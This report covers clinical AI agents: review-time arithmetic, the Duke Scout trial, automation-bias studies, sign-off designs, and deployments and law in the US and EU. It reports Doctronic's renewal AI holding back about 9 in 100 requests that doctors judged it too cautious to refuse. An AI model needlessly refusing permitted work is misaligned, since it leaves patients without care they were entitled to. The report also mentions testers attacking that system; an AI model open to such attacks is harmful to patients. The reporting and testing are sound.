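In a hypothetical example, a referral takes a doctor 10 minutes to write by hand, and an agent's draft takes 3 minutes to review. If the doctor redoes failed drafts by hand, the agent saves time only when it succeeds more than 30 percent of the time. At 46 percent, GPT-5.5's score on PhysicianBench, the doctor spends an average of 8.4 minutes per referral, saving 1.6. At 28 percent, the average is 10.2 minutes, slightly longer than working without the agent. Even a perfect agent would save only 7 minutes, because the doctor would still review every draft.

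Many failed drafts need only a small repair. If putting one right takes *k* minutes on average, the condition becomes

*p* > 1 − (*m* − *r*)/*k*.

When repair takes 8 minutes (*k* = 8), the agent breaks even at a success rate of 12.5 percent. When *k* is less than 7, it saves time at any success rate, because review and repair together take less than the 10 minutes of manual work. An all-or-nothing benchmark score can therefore understate an agent's usefulness when failures are as quick to repair as the one in Mrs. Ortega's discharge.

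Errors that the doctor misses push the threshold back up. Suppose she catches a share *d* of failed drafts, and each one she misses leads to *L* minutes of later work on phone calls, repeat tests or a new request. The average time lost to a failed draft is then *dk* + (1 − *d*)*L*, which replaces *k* in the condition. The table uses *k* = 7 and *L* = 60.

| Failed drafts caught | Average cost of a failed draft | Success rate needed |
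|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 minutes | Above 0% |
| 80% | 17.6 minutes | 60% |
| 50% | 33.5 minutes | 79% |
| 30% | 44.1 minutes | 84% |

Doctors also make mistakes when they work by hand. If 5 percent of manual referrals contained an error that took the same time to deal with later, the manual task would take 13 minutes on average, including that later time. The success rate needed in the second row would then fall from 60 to 43 percent.

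A more careful review catches more errors but takes longer. Suppose that doubling the review to 6 minutes raises the share of failed drafts caught from 80 to 95 percent. With *L* = 60, the extra 3 minutes are worthwhile only if the agent fails more than 38 percent of the time. If a missed error does as much damage as 600 minutes of lost work (*L* = 600), they are worthwhile whenever the agent fails more than about 3 percent of the time. A hospital therefore can't set one review time for all tasks, because *L* is higher for an overdose than for a clumsy sentence in a referral letter.

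### The Duke trial

Scout, which Duke built for its own staff, answers a typed request about one patient. An orchestrator plans the search and calls separate agents that look through notes, laboratory results and medications. Scout then writes an answer that links each claim to its source. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 people in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*: seven senior physicians, three trainees, three physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and seven nurses or other clinical staff. Physicians from seven specialties wrote realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion or judging whether a patient's depression had resisted treatment. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with only the record system, and the order of the tools was randomized.

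Participants timed themselves with a stopwatch and stopped it when they were comfortable handing the work over. The times with Scout therefore include writing the request, waiting, checking and correcting. After each case, participants rated their workload on scales from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Measure | Record system only | With Scout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 9.67 min | 6.03 min | 37.6% shorter |
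| Overall workload | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 |
| Effort | 41.6 | 23.6 | −18.0 |
| Mental demand | 37.6 | 21.0 | −16.6 |
| Time pressure | 33.4 | 22.4 | −11.0 |
| Frustration | 31.3 | 28.0 | −3.4 (not significant) |
| Poor performance, as participants saw it | 20.1 | 24.9 | +4.8 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saving runs from 31 to 44 percent. Senior physicians scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used Scout. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness, 0.20 higher for accuracy and 0.05 higher for relevance. All three results met the trial's non-inferiority test, which ruled out a loss of more than half a point. Only the gain in completeness was clearly different from zero.

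Participants nevertheless felt they had performed slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident in facts they gather themselves. If so, a doctor would be less sure of a summary from Scout even when it is at least as good as their own.

For the time-saving condition, *m* was 9.67 minutes, and review plus all repairs took 6.03 minutes. The trial does not separate review from repairs, so it gives no value for *r*. It also excluded participants who already knew the patients. A doctor who knows a patient well needs less time to write a summary by hand, so may save less time. Other weaknesses are that the trial had few participants, they timed themselves, and each specialty had only one grader, who had also written the task.

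No group in the trial submitted Scout's answers unchecked, so the quality scores don't show how good those answers were before people corrected them. Gao and colleagues did examine some of Scout's own output, using an LLM judge that flagged 51 claims across 70 answers. When people checked all 187 claims in five of the answers, they found that 11 of the judge's 17 flags in those answers were false alarms and that two more concerned true statements without proper citations. The remaining four claims, about 2 percent of the 187, were wrong, some because of outdated information. Checking individual claims doesn't show whether an answer left anything out.

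In a pilot that ran alongside the trial, 213 people sent Scout 6,641 requests between late September and the end of 2025, and about 70 were using it each week by the end. Users rated only 4.2 percent of answers, and gave 62.5 percent of those a four or five out of five. Staff in many specialties found uses for the tool, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't confirm the time saving.

### Keeping the system in order

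Scout later grew far beyond the pilot, reaching 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks by 6 August 2026 (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance*). New users took a course of about 11 minutes. They would recover that time after about three tasks if the trial's saving of 3.6 minutes per case held in daily use. The median model cost per task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August, well below the cost of 3.6 minutes of a physician's time.

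People still had to find and fix defects. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The team told Scout to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that task and later in its general instructions. The correction was in place by June, and no faulty summary reached a patient's chart.

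In May, the team found that one of Scout's search agents could fail partway through a task. Scout might then write an answer without evidence, because it had checked for evidence too early. The team moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before every release. Ordinary users would have had trouble diagnosing either defect from a single answer, so sign-off cannot replace central testing.

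### Notes, discharge summaries and messages

Rotenstein and colleagues linked AI scribes for visit notes to 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes of total time in the record system per eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026). Some of the saved writing time may have gone into other work in the chart, though the difference between the two figures is small. Becker's *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* also reports that time in the record outside working hours did not fall significantly.

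TechTarget reported that clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits spent 27.3 fewer minutes on documentation than those without one. This may be because practice helps, or because clinicians who save the most time use the scribe most often. The study was observational, so it does not show which explanation is correct.

Clinicians can overestimate how much time an agent saves them. In a study of discharge summaries drafted by an agent, more than 65 percent of clinicians thought they had saved time, and nearly a third thought they had saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured results were less positive, according to TechTarget. Reviewers could identify what the drafts omitted, and the omissions did not change immediate treatment decisions. Average exhaustion scores improved, but three of ten physicians who answered a survey reported a higher mental load.

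The results for patient messages are weaker still. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 health workers in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The workers used 19.4 percent of the AI-drafted replies. Better prompts had raised use from 12 to 20 percent. Turnaround was 6.76 percent faster, although staff took slightly more steps per message.

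The software in New York drafted a reply to every message, but staff never replied to 80 percent of them. If the 19.4 percent usage rate covers only messages that staff answered, they used about four of every 100 drafts. The time-saving condition counts the review of one draft, but a system that produces many unwanted drafts adds review time without saving any writing time. A simple filter that predicts which messages need a reply might help more than software that writes better drafts.

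Clinicians edit most of the AI-drafted replies to patients that they use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, adoption was low and nearly all drafts needed edits. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so reviewers had more to read. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

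*AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer. The extra time may be worthwhile for a difficult case, but it isn't for a routine refill.

### How often do clinicians accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment that demonstrated this bias. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

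Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

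Physicians given AI advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given correct advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of each group consulted the advice. If the whole difference came from the cases with errors, it was about 28 points on each of them. Part of that gap comes from correct advice helping the other group. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap is harm from the faulty advice.

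In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35 percent).

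Rates of automation bias differ partly because researchers divide by different totals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched from a correct to an incorrect judgment in 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7 percent. That total includes assessments where the advice was correct. The same calculation gives only 3 percent for Chanda and colleagues' physicians. The 35 percent figure is more useful for judging sign-off, because it shows what happens when the reviewer is the last person who can catch an error. In the tissue study, time pressure did not make switches more common, but the resulting errors seemed larger.

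*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics in which a classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but the result does not show how often they would catch a mistake.

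Warnings can help physicians judge an LLM's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from the scores of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested the two cues together, so either could have produced the gain. The advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital should accept, and the rating may lose its effect if it is nearly always green.

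Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But a doctor who works out the whole task first has already spent most of *m*, so this suits only a few high-risk decisions, such as the dose of a blood thinner. It is also incomplete, since physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer first and still abandoned 17 correct ones.

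### Four ways to sign off

A hospital can ask clinicians to approve every action, approve only actions that change the record, review a sample of finished tasks, or let low-risk actions run and allow a period for undoing them. This choice largely determines *r*.

A hypothetical clinic's agent handles 100 tasks a day that would each take 10 minutes by hand. In each task, it runs 20 searches and makes three changes to the record, one high-risk and two low-risk. A clinician needs 15 seconds to approve a search and one minute to check a change. Ten of the tasks contain one wrong change, which is equally likely to be any of the three, and a check catches half of these errors. Under sampling, a clinician checks all the changes in one task out of ten. Under the undo design, the clinician approves the high-risk change and glances at each low-risk one for five seconds, which catches a fifth of the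 errors.

| Design | Clinician time per day | Wrong changes missed | High-risk ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 800 min | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Approve only changes | 300 min | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Review one task in ten | 30 min | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Undo period for low-risk changes | 117 min | 7.0 | 1.7 |

Approving every action takes 8 minutes per task. By the *r*/*m* rule, if failed drafts were useless, the agent would have to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to save any time. The design's one real advantage, which the table leaves out, is that a doctor can catch errors early. A doctor who looks closely at Mrs. Lind's creatinine search could notice that its date range ends yesterday, before the error affects the dose. But a person who has to approve 23 actions per task may soon approve them without checking, and the agent has to wait for each approval.

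If clinicians approve only the agent's changes, checking time falls to 3 minutes per task, and a person still reviews every new order before it is placed. However, they will miss errors that began in an earlier search, as Mrs. Lind's did, unless the approval screen also shows the latest creatinine result.

Reviewing a sample takes the least work, but it protects only the patients in the sample. It is mainly used to measure how often the agent fails, so that the hospital can decide whether to keep using it. Duke combines this with individual checks. Yeh and colleagues describe how the checks required for a saved Scout request change as it is shared more widely. A user who keeps a request private has to check every answer. Before the request can be shared with up to about five people, a local team must find success rates above 85 percent for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least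 five patients. For up to about 20 people, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs, including for safety. Requests approved for the whole health system get continuing automated fact-checks and audits by an LLM judge. By August 2026, only two of 752 saved requests had reached that level.

These samples can rule out bad requests but not rare errors. If each of five patients counts as a pass or a fail, a success rate above 85 percent requires all five to pass. A request that works 70 percent of the time would pass all five about one time in six. Even 30 runs without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10 percent.

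An undo period is useful when an action is easy to reverse and nobody acts on it in the meantime. It suits a reminder to schedule a routine visit, but not a fax to an insurer or a prescription that the pharmacy has already filled. In the invented clinic, this design misses no more high-risk errors than approval of every change and takes less than half the time, but only because somebody has sorted the actions correctly. Cancelling an appointment, for example, can look harmless even when the patient needs the visit for a cancer check.

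None of the four designs deals well with required actions that the agent never took. Mrs. Ortega's missing blood test, for example, leaves the clinician no request to approve and nothing to undo. A clinician who reviews the finished discharge might notice the omission, but a screen that lists only the agent's actions will not show it. The screen should also list what the task required and mark anything missing.

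The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Clinicians are likely to do the same if a screen lets them approve an order with one click but takes ten to change the dose.

### Source links and action logs

Source links make the statements in a draft faster to check. Suppose a summary has 20 claims and a doctor needs 30 seconds to find the source of each. Checking them all takes 10 minutes, as long as writing the summary by hand in the earlier example. If links cut this to 6 seconds per claim, the check takes 2 minutes. Looking for omissions takes as long as before, because the links only lead to sources for facts the draft includes.

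Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had been right before seeing wrong AI advice kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice in 76.9 percent of cases when they saw support and 34.0 percent when they did not. The researchers did not assign support at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. A link to Mrs. Lind's March creatinine result would be accurate but would still mislead her doctor. Showing the date and any newer result beside the link would help more than the link alone.

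An action log shows where the agent searched, which makes some omissions easier to find. If the log contains no search of a patient's medications, the doctor knows to check them. But reading a full log is slow. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task on PhysicianBench, and at 10 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 7 minutes. A short list of the sources searched, their date ranges and any failed calls would give the doctor most of the benefit in much less time.

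Full logs are more useful to the people who maintain the system. Duke records every use of a saved request with its answer, citations, cost and response time. When staff find a defect, they can look up which users it may have affected, including those who approved the answer without noticing anything wrong.

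## Where are clinical agents in use, and who answers for their actions?

By December 2026, hospitals were using agents mainly to summarise charts and draft text, and a few clinicians were trying tools that prepare orders for them to sign. The agents that act without prior approval mostly do administrative jobs, such as booking appointments. Utah has agreed to let AI renew prescriptions by itself, but in August doctors were still approving every renewal. The clinician who signs a wrong order is usually the first to answer for it, but the law is much less clear when nobody has signed.

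### Tools that summarise or draft

AI chart summaries are in wide use. More than 300 organisations had Epic's version by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic reported that 68 percent of surveyed users said the summaries had shown them new information from other organisations' notes, but a user survey can't measure how often the summaries leave something out.

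Some hospitals also build their own agents with Agent Factory, Epic's no-code platform, which Epic plans to offer widely in 2027. ECU Health in North Carolina has two agents, one that summarises requests to transfer patients and one that prepares staff for discharge meetings. In HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), ECU Health reports no hallucinations from the transfer agent since launch and estimates that it saves about 20 hours of chart review a week. HLTH does not explain how staff checked for hallucinations. Finding none in a thorough search would be surprising, since Fox and colleagues found errors in nearly a third of AI scribes' notes, although summarising a chart is a different task.

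OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic on 1 September 2026, with UCSF Health in San Francisco as a pilot partner. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get an answer with links to the chart, either in ChatGPT or, at some hospitals, inside Epic. The connection is read-only, so it cannot place orders, update records or send messages to patients, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*. ChatGPT might flag that a patient has no order for a potassium test, but the doctor would have to place it.

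OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1 percent of responses safe across 27 uses and 4,363 ratings, which leaves about 39 ratings that were not "safe". OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and a safe answer can still omit something useful. UCSF's chief executive, Suresh Gunasekaran, wrote only that the tool had the potential to save time and that staff were still testing it. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the connection yet.

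Before hospitals use its tool with patients, OpenAI tells them to start with synthetic records in a test system and to have an agreement that covers patient data. Each user signs in with a personal Epic account and sees only the charts that account allows. Lubell reports in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* that hospital leaders discussing AI more generally at a conference in Chicago wanted governance, clean data and cybersecurity in place first.

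### Tools that prepare orders for sign-off

Epic's Ergo Visit summarises the chart before an outpatient visit, listens to the conversation, and drafts the note and orders for the clinician to review. Four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using it on 3 August 2026. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that five physicians outside Ochsner were also testing it.

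Epic describes a visit in which Amanda Martin, a physician assistant, saw a patient recovering from open heart surgery. While she examined the incisions and talked about diet, the software drafted orders for the ointments and medications they had discussed. Martin had already chosen the treatment, so the task was closer to the short orders that agents usually complete than to the work in PhysicianBench. Epic has not published how many drafts clinicians changed or rejected, and no independent evaluation seems to exist. The software had only nine users in the first month, so rare errors would be hard to detect even with that data.

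Heidi, an AI scribe company, also introduced agents in October with Heidi II. They can prepare charts for a day's appointments, check referral letters or search a clinic's patients for overdue tests. They work in the clinic's other software, operating it through the screen where necessary. A clinic can also save a set of steps as a "routine" that runs on a schedule, so nobody has to ask for each task.

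The agents described in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) present finished drafts for a clinician to sign, so they are less independent than the headline suggests. The ten million is the number of follow-up tasks that recorded visits generate each week, not the number that agents complete. Heidi reports 2.8 million patient interactions a week, so each visit would generate between three and four tasks. The company gives no completion or error rate for these tasks.

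Prior authorization is another early use. Epic reports that Summit Health cut the time it takes to submit a request by 42 percent, according to HIT Consultant. Four health systems have also begun using a direct connection that Epic developed with UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health. It lets Epic's software check an insurer's requirements in real time. Such a connection may help with simple requests more than a better agent would, because it avoids the websites and faxes that agents in HealthAdminBench often failed to handle.

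### What Epic plans for 2027

In October 2026, Epic announced Connectors, which let its assistants and its customers' own agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's app directory from March 2027.

*Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) quotes Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's work with outside developers, as promising that outside agents will also be able to connect to Epic through the Model Context Protocol on the same schedule. She did not specify what those agents would be allowed to do, which matters more than the connection itself. Brendan Keeler of HTD Health argued at the same event that the protocol would be limited to what Epic makes available, so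 developers may still need agents that click through screens. Epic's Seth Howard replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run where they exist.

Epic is still exploring a more ambitious use, in which agents would handle routine visits to reduce appointment delays (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Such an agent would be another drafting tool if it only collected a patient's history before a doctor took over, but if it ended the visit with a prescription, Epic would face the same legal questions as the pilot in Utah.

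### Tools that act without prior approval

Appointment booking is the clearest example of an agent acting alone. *Epic unveils AI-powered scheduling tool for patients* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes an assistant that lets patients book by text message, apparently without staff approving each booking. A wrong appointment can do harm, but the patient sees the date and can object.

Utah took a bigger step on 6 January 2026, when it announced a programme for AI prescription renewals. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind. Patients can ask Doctronic, an AI company, to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The programme covers about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, but no controlled substances or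 injections. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

The programme has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal. Doctronic will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The company was still in the first phase in August, seven months after launch. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

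Doctronic's results are among the few published from a nearly autonomous live system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the rates for the first five months, and the table converts them into outcomes per 100 requests. The conversion assumes that the doctors' verdicts on escalated cases apply to every request the AI declined to renew.

| AI's decision | Doctors' verdict | Requests per 100 |
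|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor was satisfied | 2 |
| Do not renew | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Do not renew | Doctor found the AI too cautious | 9 |

Of the renewals by Doctronic's AI, 97 percent had the support of at least one doctor. However, a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The first doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals, which is the fairer measure.

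Both figures also depend on the information the AI collected, because the doctors used it to judge the renewals. If the AI failed to ask about a new drug, the reviewer might not have known about it either. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

If the 2 renewals per 100 that satisfied neither doctor were mistakes, 10,000 requests would include about 216 of them, and checking one case in ten would miss about 194. Many might do no harm. Doctronic classified its early disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more requests. This would help some of the 9 patients it wrongly held up, but could add to the 2 doubtful renewals.

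After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a practitioner had approved every renewal, so this record is weaker evidence of the AI's safety on its own than it may seem. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found vulnerabilities, though the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

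### When a signed order is wrong

Suppose the agent misses this morning's creatinine result and drafts Mrs. Lind's enoxaparin at twice the correct daily dose. Her doctor signs the order, and she bleeds and sues. In the United States, the doctor is the prescriber, so the doctor's liability would depend mainly on whether a reasonably careful doctor would have checked her latest kidney result. Blaming the software's calculation is unlikely to be a good defense, since the result was in the chart.

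The hospital may also be liable. It is generally responsible for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it could be negligent itself if it installed the tool without testing it or ignored earlier reports of missed results. Mrs. Lind could also sue the vendor over the faulty search, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. The hospital's contract with the vendor may determine which of them ultimately pays.

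Vendors tend to put the responsibility on the user. OpenAI's instructions for the Epic connection leave clinicians responsible for reviewing the underlying record and making the decision. That is reasonable when the tool only answers questions, but harder to defend if a hospital expects a doctor to approve dozens of drafts a day and shows her too little of the chart to find a mistake.

If the hospital lets the agent place the order directly, no doctor judges the dose, though Mrs. Lind's doctor may still be at fault for failing to monitor her treatment. More of the blame shifts to the hospital, which chose to remove the approval step, and to the vendor, which can no longer argue that a clinician was supposed to catch the error.

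The order may also be unlawful in itself. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Hospitals already let nurses and pharmacists start some treatments under protocols that doctors approved in advance, but it is far from settled whether a hospital could extend such a protocol to software.

Utah granted Doctronic a waiver, agreeing not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The waiver does not by itself protect Doctronic from a patient's lawsuit.

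### What the FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as a patient's chart, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the decision does not rely mainly on the software.

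The FDA revised its reading of these criteria on 6 January 2026. The main change is that it will now generally not enforce its rules on software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

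A draft of Mrs. Lind's order could qualify for the exemption because there is one usual dose for her weight and kidney function, and a doctor receives the recommendation. The tool would also have to show the creatinine value it used and its date, so that the doctor could check the basis for the dose. An order placed without sign-off fits the exemption poorly because no professional receives a recommendation to review.

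| | Draft that a doctor signs | Order placed without sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Answers for the prescription | May answer for poor monitoring |
| Hospital | Answers for its staff and its choice of tool | Also answers for removing the approval step |
| Vendor | May answer for a defect | May answer for a defect, with no doctor's signature to point to |
| FDA exemption | Possible | Does not fit |
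| Prescribing laws | The doctor's signature meets them | Needs a waiver or another legal basis |

The FDA may choose not to act on software that falls outside the exemption. It has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's case, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Congress also exempted software for administrative work such as billing and scheduling, so an agent that only books appointments raises few regulatory questions.

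### European law and insurers' decisions

The European Union is stricter about drafts. Its Medical Device Regulation usually puts software intended to inform treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An outside body must then assess the software before it can be sold. A tool that calculates blood thinner doses would probably need this assessment even if a doctor signed every order.

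Medical AI that needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Manufacturers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and stop them. The Act does not require a person to approve each action in advance, so it would not by itself forbid an agent from placing an order without sign-off, though national prescribing laws might. For medical devices, these duties were not due to apply before August 2027.

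European patients will soon find it easier to sue a vendor. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. In Mrs. Lind's case, a search that left out the newest result could be a defect.

Some rules already require insurers to have a human review decisions, mainly denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans, likewise require a physician or other suitable professional to review such a denial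 before the plan issues it.

In many cases, an insurer's agent could therefore approve Mrs. Ortega's scan by itself, but it could only prepare a refusal, not issue one. This protects patients from automatic denials, but not from the other failure in Chen and colleagues' test, where the clinic's and insurer's agents passed a case back and forth and never finished it.

### Should routine actions run without approval?

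Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, argues that waiting for a renewal is itself dangerous. He attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. The second figure includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help. Still, a patient with high blood pressure who runs out of tablets on a Friday may be safer with an automatic renewal than with none.

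Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, defends the experiment on narrower grounds, saying that Utah created its waiver programme to respond quickly as AI disrupts industries. A company can apply if current law forbids its product or is unclear, and Boyd says applicants would argue that legislators probably never meant to block such technology. An approved company works under temporary rules specific to it for one to three years. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *AI is coming for primary care* that an executive from a wearables company went much further at the HLTH conference in November, predicting "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

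The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's programme immediately. The board's chair, Alan Smith, and ten other members wrote in April that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared, or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it learned of the programme only after launch. Boyd's office has since set up a working group with the board.

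Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, takes a position between the two. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and take exams for years before they get a licence.

Epic's executives distinguish administrative tasks from decisions about care. Jackie Gerhart, its chief medical officer, would like agents to make the phone calls that clinics don't have enough doctors to make. Epic's *Newsweek Explores Agentic AI in Healthcare* gives the examples of contacting patients who missed an appointment and scheduling laboratory work. According to TechTarget, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, emphasises the judgment, common sense and empathy that people bring to decisions about care.

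Much of the dispute over refills depends on how practices handle them now. The board describes a careful reassessment by a clinician. But if busy practices often renew a prescription after a glance at the medication list, an AI that asks every patient about side effects and checks for interactions could be an improvement. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses ordinary practice as the comparison when considering whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing records.

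Access to records matters most for drugs that need laboratory monitoring. A patient can tell a chatbot that she feels dizzy, but she may not know that her potassium was high last week. A practice that has her chart can see the result, though staff don't always look. Doctronic's results come from comparing the AI with reviewers who had the same information, not with a clinic that has the full record, so they can't show whether the AI's renewals are as safe as the ones they would replace.
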